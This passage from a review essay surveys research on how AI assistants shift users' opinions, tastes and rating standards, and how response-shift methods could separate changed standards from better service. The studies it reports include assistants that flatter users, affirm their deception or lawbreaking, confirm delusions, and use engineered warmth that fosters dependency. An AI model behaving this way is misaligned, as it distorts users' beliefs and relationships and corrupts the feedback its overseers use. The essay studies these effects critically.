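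| Summaries read | Average opinion | Effect compared with Wikipedia (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual answers. A d of 0.14 is small. If answers follow a bell curve, a random reader of the default summaries will be more liberal than a random reader of Wikipedia about 54 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect.

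The result for the default summaries is also fragile. Shu and colleagues found no significant effect when they analyzed liberal, moderate and conservative readers separately, and a further statistical test gave moderate evidence of no effect in each group. The liberal framing moved all three groups by about a fifth of a point, while the conservative framing clearly moved only conservatives.

The experiment compared a chatbot with Wikipedia, so it shows that the two sources lead to slightly different opinions, but not which of them is neutral. Wikipedia is a sensible comparison for measuring influence, because a person without a chatbot would quite likely have looked the event up there. The difference of a tenth of a point came from reading two short texts. *AI's hidden bias*, an AlphaGalileo press release about the study, says the effects could compound in people who often ask chatbots for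 facts. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test repeated use.

### Tastes and purchases

Long before chatbots existed, researchers found that software could shift people's tastes. In 2003 Dan Cosley and colleagues asked users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, to rate films they had already rated. The site displayed a predicted rating for each film, and the researchers had made some predictions too high or too low. Users' new ratings moved towards the prediction whether or not it was accurate. The films had not changed, so the change must have been in the users or in how they used the scale. Unlike the people who wrote with a biased assistant, these users could detect the systems that manipulated predictions.

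Ten years later Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues studied the question in the laboratory. They showed people a system's predicted rating for a television programme or a joke and asked for their own rating. In the joke experiment they raised or lowered the predictions by various amounts, and people's ratings moved in proportion. The effect depended on how reliable people thought the system was, which suggests that they weren't just repeating the number they saw. In a later study the same group found that randomly assigned song recommendations changed how much people were willing to pay for the songs.

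Unlike the opinion experiments, these experiments measured the score itself, but they don't show whether anyone's taste changed. Suppose a person gives a joke four stars after seeing a prediction of four. The prediction may have made her find the joke funnier, or she may have been unsure between three and four and chosen four because of the prediction. Only the first is a change in her standard. The second would be expected if people often work out their preferences while answering, as Slovic's casino experiment suggests.

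There is less evidence on whether language-model assistants change users' tastes. Tobias Werner and colleagues reported in 2024 that a conversational model could steer which products people preferred. The experiment by Shi and colleagues changed people's willingness to turn to an AI for emotional support. That change seems to matter more for satisfaction scores than a shift in opinions about fracking, because someone who has come to prefer talking to an AI will probably rate many of its conversations more highly.

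### What remains when the assistant is gone

Some experiments measure people's answers only while the AI is still helping. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* reports an experiment in which people chose traits to describe men and women, first alone and then with suggestions from ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned participants to receive suggestions that reinforced gender stereotypes, challenged them or were neutral. Answers followed the suggestions strongly in both directions, but participants may have accepted suggestions without believing them.

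A better test is to take the AI away. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people classified images in a made-up medical task with the help of a fictitious AI that made a particular kind of error. When they then did the task alone, they made the same kind of error. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes a subtler version of this test, in which participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad. They did 150 rounds without help, then 300 rounds with a slightly biased AI, giving their own answer in each of these later rounds before seeing the AI's. Working with the AI made their own answers more biased than they had been at the start.

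Those tasks have little to do with opinions, and they measure effects just after using the AI or between one piece of advice and the next. For longer periods, the best evidence comes from experiments on deliberate persuasion. Costello, Pennycook and Rand had about 2,200 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. In a much larger British study of political persuasion in 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that roughly 40% of the immediate effect remained after a month.

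A conversation with an AI can therefore change a belief for weeks. Both experiments used models to change people's minds by giving reasons, and at least in the first, the change made beliefs more accurate. The writing and history experiments are closer to everyday use, where an assistant favours one side without saying so, but nobody followed up with the participants to see whether the shift lasted.

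### What 1.5 million conversations can reveal

Experiments can show that influence is possible, but not how often it happens in normal use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, between 12 and 19 December 2025. The four researchers, two of whom worked at Anthropic, used Claude models to screen and grade the conversations so that people did not have to read private exchanges. More than 95% of the grades fell within one level of a human's grade, though this is a lenient test because the scale had only four levels.

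The researchers looked for three ways in which a conversation might lead someone away from the truth or from their own values:

- *Reality distortion potential* means that the conversation could give the user false beliefs. In severe cases the assistant confirmed delusions, for example that government agencies were following the user.
- *Value judgment distortion potential* means that the user handed moral judgements to the assistant, for example by asking it to rule on whether a partner was abusive and accepting the verdict.
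- *Action distortion potential* means that the user handed over decisions or actions that depend on their values. Some people asked for complete scripts of romantic messages and appeared to send them word for word.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues point out that at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. The other two kinds were rarer, though each appeared more than once in 10,000 conversations. Moderate cases were more common, and their frequency depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

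The researchers also examined user ratings in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, of all three kinds, got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. One would expect this if approval sometimes rewards distortion, as Williams and colleagues found with simulated users. Training on these ratings alone would push a model towards such conversations. Anthropic's own preference model, which predicts human ratings and supplies the reward in training, did not have this effect to any large degree. When the researchers used it to choose among Claude's replies to 360 difficult prompts, distorting replies became neither much more nor much less common.

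In a smaller group of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that the distortion had actually happened. The thumbs-up rate was above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and well below average when they had acted or made a value judgement against their own values. Some of this pattern comes from how the researchers identified the cases. They recognised false beliefs partly from remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", and actions against the user's values partly from expressions of regret. Since grateful users tend to press thumbs-up and regretful users tend not to, the difference in ratings doesn't by itself show that people reward influence they don't notice and punish influence they do.

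Transcripts also cannot show a lasting change in the user. Suppose a woman ends a conversation convinced that her neighbours are spying on her, after the assistant has agreed with her for an hour. We cannot tell from her transcript whether she already believed this last week, whether she would have reached the same conclusion on an internet forum, or whether she will still believe it next month. Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately, so they had no baseline, comparison group or follow-up. They found that users in conversations like hers usually sought out the false belief and built on it, so many may already have held it.

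The same problem affects their finding that distortion potential became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The increase could reflect a change in the assistant, in who chose to leave ratings, or in how willing those people were to discuss personal matters, and the researchers do not claim to know which.

### When people hold their ground

Researchers at the University of Michigan reported in 2026 that people often discount an AI that disagrees with them. Similarly, in the task with happy and sad faces, participants changed their answer in only about a third of the rounds in which the AI gave a different one.

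*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments that seem to point the other way. Participants talked with an AI that presented itself as either a person or an AI and tried to change their minds. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded. Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind but assume that an AI's can't be changed, so they don't bother to argue with it. Arguing strengthens people's views by making them come up with supporting reasons, so those who argue less are easier to persuade. The advantage of presenting as an AI shrank when the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, or gave them the goal of persuading it. It disappeared when participants got a one-way message that they could not answer.

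The two findings are compatible, since people may discount an AI's objections a good deal and still discount them less than a human's. Whether someone has resisted also depends on the measure. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) distinguishes whether a person switches sides after hearing from an AI from how far their confidence moves. Someone who goes from certain to only fairly sure that a claim is true has resisted by the first measure but not by the second. Over many conversations, small losses of confidence could add up.

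Users also have to notice a disagreement before they can discount it. The people who wrote with a biased assistant mostly thought it was balanced, and the history readers got accurate summaries with nothing obvious to object to. Users have little reason to resist an assistant that never appears to disagree with them. Even noticing may not be enough, since participants who were warned about the bias still shifted their opinions.

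If people discount disagreement and accept agreement, assistants will mostly strengthen opinions their users already hold. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found this effect in conflicts between people. Across 11 leading models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, including when users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a flattering AI made people more convinced they were in the right and less willing to take responsibility or make up with the other person.

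### Did the changed opinion change the score?

Cheng and colleagues also found that participants trusted and preferred the flattering models. Theirs is one of the few experiments to measure both a change in the user's judgement and the user's opinion of the assistant. Flattery affected both, but we cannot tell whether one caused the other. A man who hears that he was right to shout at his brother may like the assistant because he has always liked people taking his side. Or the conversation may have convinced him that shouting was justified, so that advice to apologise, which he would have accepted that morning, now seems foolish. In the second case his ratings changed because his standard did, but the data can't distinguish this from the first case.

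The other researchers did not ask people to rate the same reply before and after their opinions changed. Williams-Ceci and colleagues knew what people had thought before the task and asked whether the suggestions were balanced. People who have come to share an assistant's slant are presumably less likely to see it as a slant, but none of the accounts of the experiment connects the two answers. Shu and colleagues compared opinions, not how readers rated the summaries. Adomavicius and colleagues concentrated on ratings of programmes and jokes. Cosley and colleagues asked users about the system as well as the films, and learned that users could detect manipulation. But those users were reacting to how the system behaved, which does not show whether changes in their tastes affected their opinion of it. Sharma and colleagues had ratings of the assistant but no record of what the users had believed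 beforehand. So there is good evidence that assistants can change opinions, but very little about how much of a rise in satisfaction scores comes from such changes.

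## Do users come to expect different things after weeks of use?

A person can change her mind in one conversation, but her expectations of an assistant take longer to change because they depend on what she is used to. To observe this change, researchers have to keep the assistant the same for weeks while the same people rate it repeatedly. If the ratings then change, the cause is probably a change in the users.

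### Four weeks with an unchanging assistant

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, did this with 2,028 adults who resembled the UK population in age, gender and race. The trial is separate from *PRISM-X*. Every weekday for four weeks, participants talked for five to ten minutes with Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. The researchers varied how strongly the model sought a relationship with the user, for example by joking, expressing feelings, claiming to have had its own experiences and showing interest in the person. To do this, they multiplied a *steering vector*, a set of numbers, by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 and added the result to the model's internal activations. At −1 the model was cold and formal, and at 1 it was effusive.

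Each participant kept the same setting throughout, and users could hardly override it. In a test with simulated requests to behave more like a close friend or more like a tool, models that got their manner from written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or UK policy, and gave only half of them a model that remembered earlier conversations.

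After every conversation, participants rated the assistant from 0 to 100 for how engaging, likeable and helpful it was. Once a week they answered questions about their attachment to it. The table compares the warm settings (above 0) with the cold ones (below 0).

| What participants reported | Warm minus cold, average over the month | What happened over time |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant was engaging | +7.4 points | The warm assistants' lead fell from 11 points to 4 |
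| The assistant was helpful | +0.2 points (no reliable difference) | The comparison stayed level |
| They felt sad that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 points | Rose in all groups, faster with warm assistants |
| They felt understood by the assistant | +10.3 points | Fell in all groups, faster with warm assistants |

The warm assistants' lead in engagingness shrank because their ratings fell by 0.17 points per session while the cold assistants' ratings rose by 0.19. Boredom with the study cannot explain this, because it would have lowered both groups' ratings. Nor can the assistant's memory, which made no difference to the ratings. Participants most likely got used to how warm or cold their assistant was. On the first day they could only compare it with other assistants they had used, but by the twentieth session they could also compare it with their nineteen earlier conversations.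 Expectations are part of the standard by which users judge an assistant, so that standard seems to have risen in the warm group and fallen in the cold group.

The decline may reflect fatigue rather than a new standard. A joke is less funny the tenth time, even to someone whose sense of humour hasn't changed. If the warm assistant had become as engaging as before after a two-week break, that would have pointed to fatigue, but the trial did not include a break. The conversations themselves may also have changed, because the setting fixed only the assistant's manner, while participants chose their own topics and wrote half of each conversation.

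Ratings of helpfulness were steadier, although they depended on the topic. Ratings from participants who discussed personal matters fell by 0.28 points per session relative to ratings from those who discussed policy, or about five points over the month. A company would therefore have recorded a different trend depending on whether it asked users if they had enjoyed a conversation or if it had helped them.

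Kirk and colleagues conclude that developers who train on ratings of single conversations overestimate how much people will like warmth later. The data support this, but warm assistants still had the higher average rating over the month, so a developer who trained on all four weeks of ratings would also have chosen warmth. If both trends had continued in a straight line, the lead would have vanished after about 31 sessions, but four weeks is too short to tell whether it would have.

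### Liking the assistant less and wanting it more

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish between *liking*, the pleasure an experience gives, and *wanting*, the drive to seek or continue it. The two usually go together, as when people return to a café because they enjoy it. But people can want something without liking it, like a gambler who keeps going back to a slot machine he no longer enjoys.

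Kirk and colleagues measured liking by how engaging and likeable participants rated the assistant, and wanting mainly by *separation distress*, the sadness people reported when the week's conversations ended. Separation distress rose by an average of 1.9 points a week. At the end of the month, people with warm assistants also reported a stronger intention to seek AI companionship, by 5.8 points after adjusting for their answers at the start. Warmth made no measurable difference to participants' emotional or social health, so better health does not appear to explain why they wanted more.

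In a parallel trial, 1,506 other people talked to the assistant only once. A month later, those who had talked to a warm version were no more interested in AI companionship than those who had talked to a cold one. This suggests that interest in AI companionship takes repeated use to develop. Comparing the two trials gives weaker evidence than comparing groups within either trial, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them.

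The researchers then looked at whether each participant's liking and wanting had risen or fallen. Both rose in 45% of participants and both fell in 18%. In 14%, liking rose but wanting did not. The remaining 23% wanted the assistant more but liked it less, which the researchers treat as an early sign of dependency. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who had a warm assistant instead of a cold one. Overall, liking rose in 59% of participants and fell in 41%.

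The dependency pattern is easy to overinterpret because it requires only that one trend rise and the other fall, however slightly. Much of the rise in separation distress also came in the final week, when participants were about to lose both the assistant and a paid daily routine. A behavioural test gives the pattern some support. At the end, participants could say goodbye to the assistant or finish immediately for the same pay, and 44% said goodbye. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as after a single conversation.

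Satisfaction is hard to measure because liking and wanting affect different signals. A user who enjoys the assistant less but misses it more will give lower ratings and may come back more often. Training on ratings would then discourage assistant behavior that training on return visits would encourage, and neither signal shows whether the service has improved.

### Feeling understood by an assistant with no memory

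Users can also carry changed expectations over to other people. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) examined this in five studies with 3,075 people in the United States. The researchers first asked 228 people what support they would want in a personal situation. Participants wanted understanding and validation much more from someone close to them than from an AI. But when 391 others discussed a situation with an AI, a sycophantic version gave them more of both than a neutral version, by their own ratings. Its advice was no more informative.

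The main study lasted three weeks and included 1,364 people. One group talked to a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which affirmed their views. Another talked to a neutral version, and a second model removed any validating language from its replies. A third talked to a version that challenged them, and a control group used no AI. People in the AI groups each had 12 conversations about questionable plans, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

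Participants felt increasingly understood by both the sycophantic and the neutral assistant, and the increase was steeper for the sycophantic one. No other rating they gave after each conversation went up. The researchers wiped the chat history after each conversation, so the assistant knew no more about the user in the last session than in the first, and the change must have come from the user's side. The ratings fit two explanations. People may have learned to explain their problems better and received more fitting replies, which would be an improvement in the service, or they may have come to accept general sympathy as understanding, which would mean their standard had dropped.

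This result also conflicts with Kirk and colleagues' finding that people felt less understood as the weeks went by. Kirk and colleagues asked once a week, combined understanding with feelings of connection, and had half of their participants debate policy. Ibrahim and colleagues asked after every conversation, all of them personal. Any of these differences might matter, and neither trial has been repeated with the other's questions, so it is too early to say that feeling understood generally grows with use.

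### Did the bar for other people rise?

Participants with the sycophantic assistant were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, rating them 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. Both groups spent as much time with other people, so Ibrahim and colleagues believe that the sycophantic group's perception of those people had changed. People in the neutral group felt more understood by humans than by the AI, by 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 in the sycophantic group. In the researchers' analysis, this narrower gap accounted for 41% of the effect on social satisfaction, whereas feeling understood by the AI did not account for it on its own.

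They suggest that the assistant raised users' expectations of other people. Friends need time and explanation before they understand, which looks like a failing next to an assistant that always seems to understand. A separate experiment with 592 people is consistent with this. After one conversation, participants who had talked to the sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to make a friend, relative or partner understand the same situation than those who had talked to the neutral AI.

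The difference in satisfaction is small, however. A randomly chosen member of the sycophantic group would be less satisfied than a randomly chosen member of the neutral group about 56 times in 100. The researchers also preregistered the measure as exploratory, so it was not a main test. The finding compares two groups who both talked to an AI every other day, because the people without an AI completed only the opening and closing surveys. The neutral assistant could therefore have made people happier with their social lives while the sycophantic one had no effect.

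Even if the sycophantic assistant did lower satisfaction, it could have done so without raising users' standards. Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether it turned users against the people they had described. Among 1,099 participants, one conversation did not make people blame the other person more, though twelve might.

A more serious possibility is that the interactions themselves got worse. The sycophantic assistant's advice was less considerate of others and more focused on the user, and people said they were more likely to follow it. Someone who takes its advice to refuse a friend a favour may well have a less pleasant dinner with that friend the next week. She would then give a lower score even if her standard hadn't changed. Spending the same amount of time with others doesn't rule this out, because people can get on worse with friends they see just as often.

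The statistical analysis doesn't settle the matter either. The researchers randomly assigned the assistants, but not the gap between how well participants felt understood by people and by the AI. Suppose a participant quarrels with her sister, and then feels less understood by people and less satisfied with her social life. The gap would narrow as her satisfaction fell, even if she never compared her sister with a chatbot. Moreover, if the sycophantic group had become harder to satisfy in this respect, one would expect them to feel less understood by other people than the neutral group did, but the difference was not significant. The researchers' interpretation remains plausible, but to show that participants' standards had changed, they would need to have participants judge the same human conversation before and after the three weeks.

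People seem to prefer the sycophantic assistant when they can compare it with others. In the last of the five studies, 500 people tried all three assistants without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, not that its advice was more useful.

### Trials of everyday assistants

The evidence from assistants that people already use is thinner, but some of it points towards higher ratings. In Shi and colleagues' 28-day trial with ChatGPT, the share of participants who would talk to an AI about personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%. The share who would talk to a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. (People could choose both.)

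Their laboratory experiments suggest how such a change could affect satisfaction. Among people who talked to an AI, those who had wanted one rated the conversation as more empathic and satisfying than those who had wanted a human. But an AI grader found the replies equally empathic in both groups, so people's prior preferences seem to have affected their ratings more than the replies did. If a month of use makes more people want an AI, ratings could rise with no improvement in the replies. This is an inference from two separate experiments, and people who start out wanting an AI may differ in other ways from those who come to want one.

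*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) reports a smaller experiment from 2024 that did find rising satisfaction. For five weeks, 89 people used ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi for at least ten minutes a day to talk about stress, personal struggles and similar matters, while another 60 kept to their normal habits. The daily users' satisfaction and attachment grew, and they perceived the assistants as more empathic, but they did not report becoming more dependent. Unlike Kirk and colleagues, the researchers studied commercial products, which the companies could have improved during the five weeks.

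In *Bloom* (2025), a four-week study of a physical activity coach that used a language model, user experience ratings fell in both the treatment and control groups. The study reported no significance tests, so it only weakly suggests that satisfaction may fall after people get to know a product.

### Harsher votes on models that stayed the same

Much stronger evidence of falling ratings comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions did not change. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes grew by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%.

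In their model, a voter rejects both answers when max(q_a, q_b) < r, where q_a and q_b are the quality she perceives in each answer and r is the lowest quality she accepts. Rejections can increase because r rises or because she notices more faults, which lowers q. The researchers cannot tell from the votes which of these happened, but both are changes in the voter. Rejections could also increase if visitors asked harder questions. The trend remained after controlling for language, subject and difficulty, and it was still 1.30 points a month for easy English requests. The records contain no text, so the researchers could not check whether the trend held for identical questions.

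Some of the change occurred within individual voters. Among those whom Chen and colleagues could follow for at least a month, rejections rose by 1.90 points a month. They identified voters by network address, so a few "voters" may have been several people. New visitors who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote, presumably because they had used better assistants elsewhere. Dana might therefore lower her rating of an unchanged assistant because a competing assistant improved.

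Voters became harsher, but when they did pick a winner in 2024, they picked the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the start. This resembles Dana taking the same number of points off every service, which lowers every score but keeps the order the same. Seeing a strong model in one round did not make a voter harsher in the next, so voters' standards seem to have risen slowly.

Rising standards can also hide progress. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. But "both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes on the site in the first month and 20.6% in the last. A company that tracked only that share would see no improvement.

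Habituation limits the argument that training on approval rewards an assistant for changing users. Carroll and colleagues' theorem applies when users would be happier on average, in the long run, with their new standards. A user who has come to take good service for granted is harder to please, so the assistant gains less from having changed her.

Changing expectations can also produce ratings that don't reward an assistant for being good from the start. Suppose Dana gives a 6 to service as good as last month's, and adds or subtracts a point for each point of quality above or below it. Before she starts, she is used to quality 5. An assistant that offers quality 8 for three months earns 9, 6 and 6. One that offers quality 5 for two months and then 8 earns 6, 6 and 9. Both total 21, so a company that adds up her ratings has no reason to prefer the first assistant. Real users adapt less completely.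 In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the warm assistants led by 11 points at first and still led by 4 after twenty sessions.

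## How can better service be told apart from a changed standard?

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the assistant stayed the same for a month, so any change in the ratings most likely came from the users. Companies rarely have that advantage because they update an assistant while its users are changing too. Researchers in education and medicine faced the same problem decades ago and developed ways to separate the two effects.

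Doctors often ask patients to rate their own pain, tiredness or quality of life before and after a treatment. Surprisingly, people with a life-threatening disease sometimes report that their quality of life is steady or improving. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021) explain in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* that such findings suggest patients understand the questions differently as they go through new experiences. Health researchers call this *response shift*, a change in the standard a person uses to answer the same question.

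### Three kinds of response shift

The term comes from education. In 1979 Howard and colleagues evaluated a programme meant to make people less dogmatic. Afterwards participants rated themselves as more dogmatic than before, although in interviews they described the programme as beneficial. Howard attributed the higher ratings to a change in what participants considered "very dogmatic". Presumably they had learned to notice habits in themselves that they used to overlook.

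In 1999 Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz combined this idea with earlier work on change in organisations and distinguished three kinds of response shift.

*Recalibration* is a change in a person's internal scale. Vanier and colleagues give the example of a man who rates his back pain 5 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain he can imagine. Then he has kidney colic, learns what worse pain feels like, and rates the same back pain 3. Similarly, someone may rate an assistant's translation 9 because she has never seen a better one, then rate the same translation 6 after a month with a stronger assistant.

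*Reprioritisation* is a change in how much each part of the judgement counts. After a car crash that permanently limits someone's movement, friendships may come to matter more to their quality of life than physical fitness. A student might judge an assistant mainly by its friendliness in October and by how closely it follows the syllabus in May.

*Reconceptualisation* is a change in what a person takes a question to be about. Someone who has been through depression may come to see exhaustion as part of mental health. A user rating how well an assistant "understands" him may at first mean that it grasped the details of his quarrel with his brother, and later only that it was sympathetic. Such a change is one possible explanation for Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that people felt increasingly understood by an assistant with no memory.

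The kinds can be hard to separate. *Response shifting*, a synthesis of 14 qualitative studies, found that reprioritisation and reconceptualisation commonly occurred together. Unlike the other two, recalibration cannot change which of two services a person prefers, because it only moves scores up or down the scale. Dana came to prefer the brisk service to the careful one, so recalibration alone cannot explain her scores. She must also have started to care less about sources, or to mean something different by a good answer.

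Vanier and colleagues define response shift as a change in what people report that is not fully explained by a change in what the question is meant to measure. This definition works best when there is something to measure apart from the rating, such as accuracy, which someone can check by seeing whether the assistant's references exist. But if a company only wants to know how pleasant users find its assistant, the rating may be all there is, and it's unclear what a corrected score would measure more accurately.

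### Re-rating the past

Howard and colleagues also proposed a remedy, the *then-test*. People rate themselves before and after a programme. Immediately after the second rating, they rate how they were before the programme by their present standard, without trying to remember their first rating. *Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* gives the example of a patient, Bill, who rated his pain 8 before radiotherapy and 5 afterwards. Looking back, he thinks the 8 should have been a 6. His pain therefore improved by one point, not three, and the other two points are recalibration.

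Dana rated the service 6 in month one and 8 in month three. If someone asks her in month three to rate the month-one service again, she gives it a 7. The then-test attributes one point of the rise to better service (8 − 7) and one to her changed standard (7 − 6).

This is the more flattering of the two accounts of Dana's scores. The other account, in which the service got a point worse, needs R_0(a_1), which a then-test doesn't measure. A then-test always applies the later standard. That is reasonable for Bill, who knows more about pain than he used to. It is less reasonable for Dana if three months of brisk replies gave her a liking for them, because the then-test would count that liking in the assistant's favour.

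### Memory and expectation

The then-test also requires people to remember how things were. Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues (2015), in *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, checked whether they do. They asked 24 cancer patients in Amsterdam to think aloud while answering seven questions about their quality of life, once around the start of radiotherapy and again about six weeks later. The patients also did a then-test at the second interview. They considered the same period as in the first interview, and described it in a similar way, in only 60 of 162 then-test answers. One 78-year-old man, asked whether his health had interfered with his social life in the week before the first interview, described the time before his cancer diagnosis.

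The then-test did not keep the standard constant either. When the researchers compared what patients measured themselves against, they found 83 differences between the second interview's ordinary answers and its then-test answers, given minutes apart, and 70 between the first and second interviews. These numbers are rough, because there were only 24 patients and the coding scheme counts any difference in content. But the then-test is meant to compare answers based on the same standard, so it would be expected to produce fewer differences than the two interviews did.

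People also fill gaps in memory with a theory of how they must have changed. According to Vanier and colleagues, a person first assesses her present state, then works backwards using her belief about whether things have changed. If she expects a course to have taught her a lot, she will remember knowing less than she did. *Assessment of two different types of bias* reports that medical students rated their earlier abilities lower in retrospect than they had at the time. This raised their apparent progress by 3.3%, and seeing the past and present ratings side by side added another 1.4%, possibly because students who believed they had learned a lot exaggerated the difference. These effects are small, but they could be larger for assistants, because many users have heard that AI improves every few months and may assume that last year's version was worse.

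### How large the shifts are, and how far the methods agree

Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues (2023), in *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, reviewed 150 health studies, of which 130 detected response shift. Most studies ran many tests, though, and only 793 of the 4,868 tests (16.3%) detected a shift. The typical recalibration was small, with a Cohen's d between 0.2 and 0.3, and the other two kinds of response shift were smaller still. Sawatzky, Verdam and colleagues (2024) added more studies in a follow-up with the same title and put the average at 0.30. They ignored the direction of each shift, so random variation alone would have produced an average above zero. The average was 0.27 when less than a month separated the measurements and 0.45 when more than a year did, though the second figure comes from only 14 groups of patients.

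A small change in the group average can also hide large changes in individual users. If an assistant makes half its users stricter and half more lenient, the average may not move.

The methods' results differ a good deal. The main alternative to the then-test is a *structural equation model*, which researchers fit to a whole questionnaire without asking any extra questions. Suppose a questionnaire covers walking, sleep and mood, and patients' answers about sleep fall much further than their general decline would predict. The model treats the difference as a change in how patients read the sleep question. *Impact of response shift on change in patient-reported outcomes* (Verdam, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compares the effect on studies' conclusions of correcting for the shifts that each method estimated.

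| Method | Tests that detected a shift (Sawatzky and colleagues, 2023) | Studies in which correction changed a result (Verdam and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Then-test | 39.2% | 56 of 71 |
| Structural equation model | 7.7% (16.4% for recalibration only) | 5 of 17 |

The fair comparison in the middle column is between 39.2% and 16.4%, since the then-test can detect only recalibration. Sawatzky and colleagues suggest that researchers using the then-test find more because they usually test each question separately, which creates more chances for a false alarm. Researchers also have to plan a then-test in advance, so those who use one are probably looking for response shift.

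Each method can also go wrong in its own way. *Critical examination of current response shift methods* (Sébille, Lix and colleagues, 2021) found none of 11 methods best overall. In one of its examples, patients might rate their worst pain lower because they have got used to it, or because they are taking painkillers that work only on acute pain. A structural equation model would flag both cases, but only the first is a response shift. The models also assume that most questions keep their meaning. An assistant that made its users more generous about everything would break that assumption, and the change would look like better service.

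Correcting for response shift changed at least one result in 61 of the 89 studies that Verdam and colleagues could assess. Usually it changed the size of an effect or whether it was statistically significant. It changed a decision, such as whether a treatment worked or was worth its cost, in only seven studies. In one study of 356 adolescents, mood got worse over time according to the ordinary scores but improved according to the then-test. Such reversals occurred in only 2 of 502 results, but they would matter a great deal to a company deciding whether to keep an update.

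### Everyone rates the same cases

Survey researchers found a way to compare standards without relying on memory. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, wanted to compare answers from people who understand the same question differently. They asked respondents to rate invented people, each described in a short *anchoring vignette*, on the same scale they used for themselves. *Anchoring Vignettes (II)* quotes two vignettes about mobility. Paul runs 20 km twice a week and plays soccer, Mary jogs 4 km twice a week, and neither has any problem moving.

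Suppose two people both report "mild difficulty" in moving around. The first rates Mary, a person described in a vignette, as having no difficulty, and the second rates her as having mild difficulty. Mary is the same in both cases, so the second person must be using a stricter scale. The first person moves less well than Mary and the second about as well as she does, so their mobility differs even though they gave the same answer. Salomon, Tandon and Murray (2004), in *Comparability of self rated health*, applied this method in six countries, including China, Turkey and Pakistan, where 3,012 people rated their own health and 406 of them also rated vignettes.

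The same method works for one person at two dates. If a patient rates Mary differently in June than in January, the change came from the patient. The method works only if people judge the vignettes as they judge themselves and the vignettes describe situations they know something about. Health researchers have seldom used vignettes in this way. In the 2023 review, 82 studies used the then-test, and only 11 used any of the mixed group of design methods that includes vignettes.

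### Fixed reference answers

Assistants suit this method better than health does. Nobody can show Bill his old pain again, but a company can save an assistant's replies word for word. It could build a set of *fixed reference answers*, stored replies that the same user rates again at intervals, as follows:

1. Before Dana starts using the assistant, the company collects a few dozen requests typical of her work, together with the current assistant's answers and some answers in other styles.
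2. Dana rates these on the scale she will later use for the live service. The answers carry no dates or version numbers.
3. Every month or two she rates some of the stored answers again. The company mixes in the current assistant's answers to the same requests, in random order.
4. The company compares her ratings of the stored answers at the two dates to find the change in her standard. To find the change in service, it compares her present ratings of old and new answers.

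Using the same requests keeps their difficulty constant, whereas Chatbot Arena visitors may have asked harder questions over time. Hiding the dates makes it harder for Dana to apply a theory about how much AI has improved, though she may recognise an old version by its style. The company should also hide her previous ratings and any predicted score, which could sway her as the displayed predictions swayed MovieLens users.

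The company can now obtain three of the four scores:

| Score | What Dana rates | Can the company collect it? |
|---|---|---|
| R_0(a_0) = 6 | Month-one answers, in month one | Yes, but only at the time |
| R_1(a_0) = 7 | The same stored answers, in month three | Yes, if it kept them |
| R_1(a_1) = 8 | New answers, in month three | Yes |
| R_0(a_1) = 5 | Month-three answers, in month one | Usually not |

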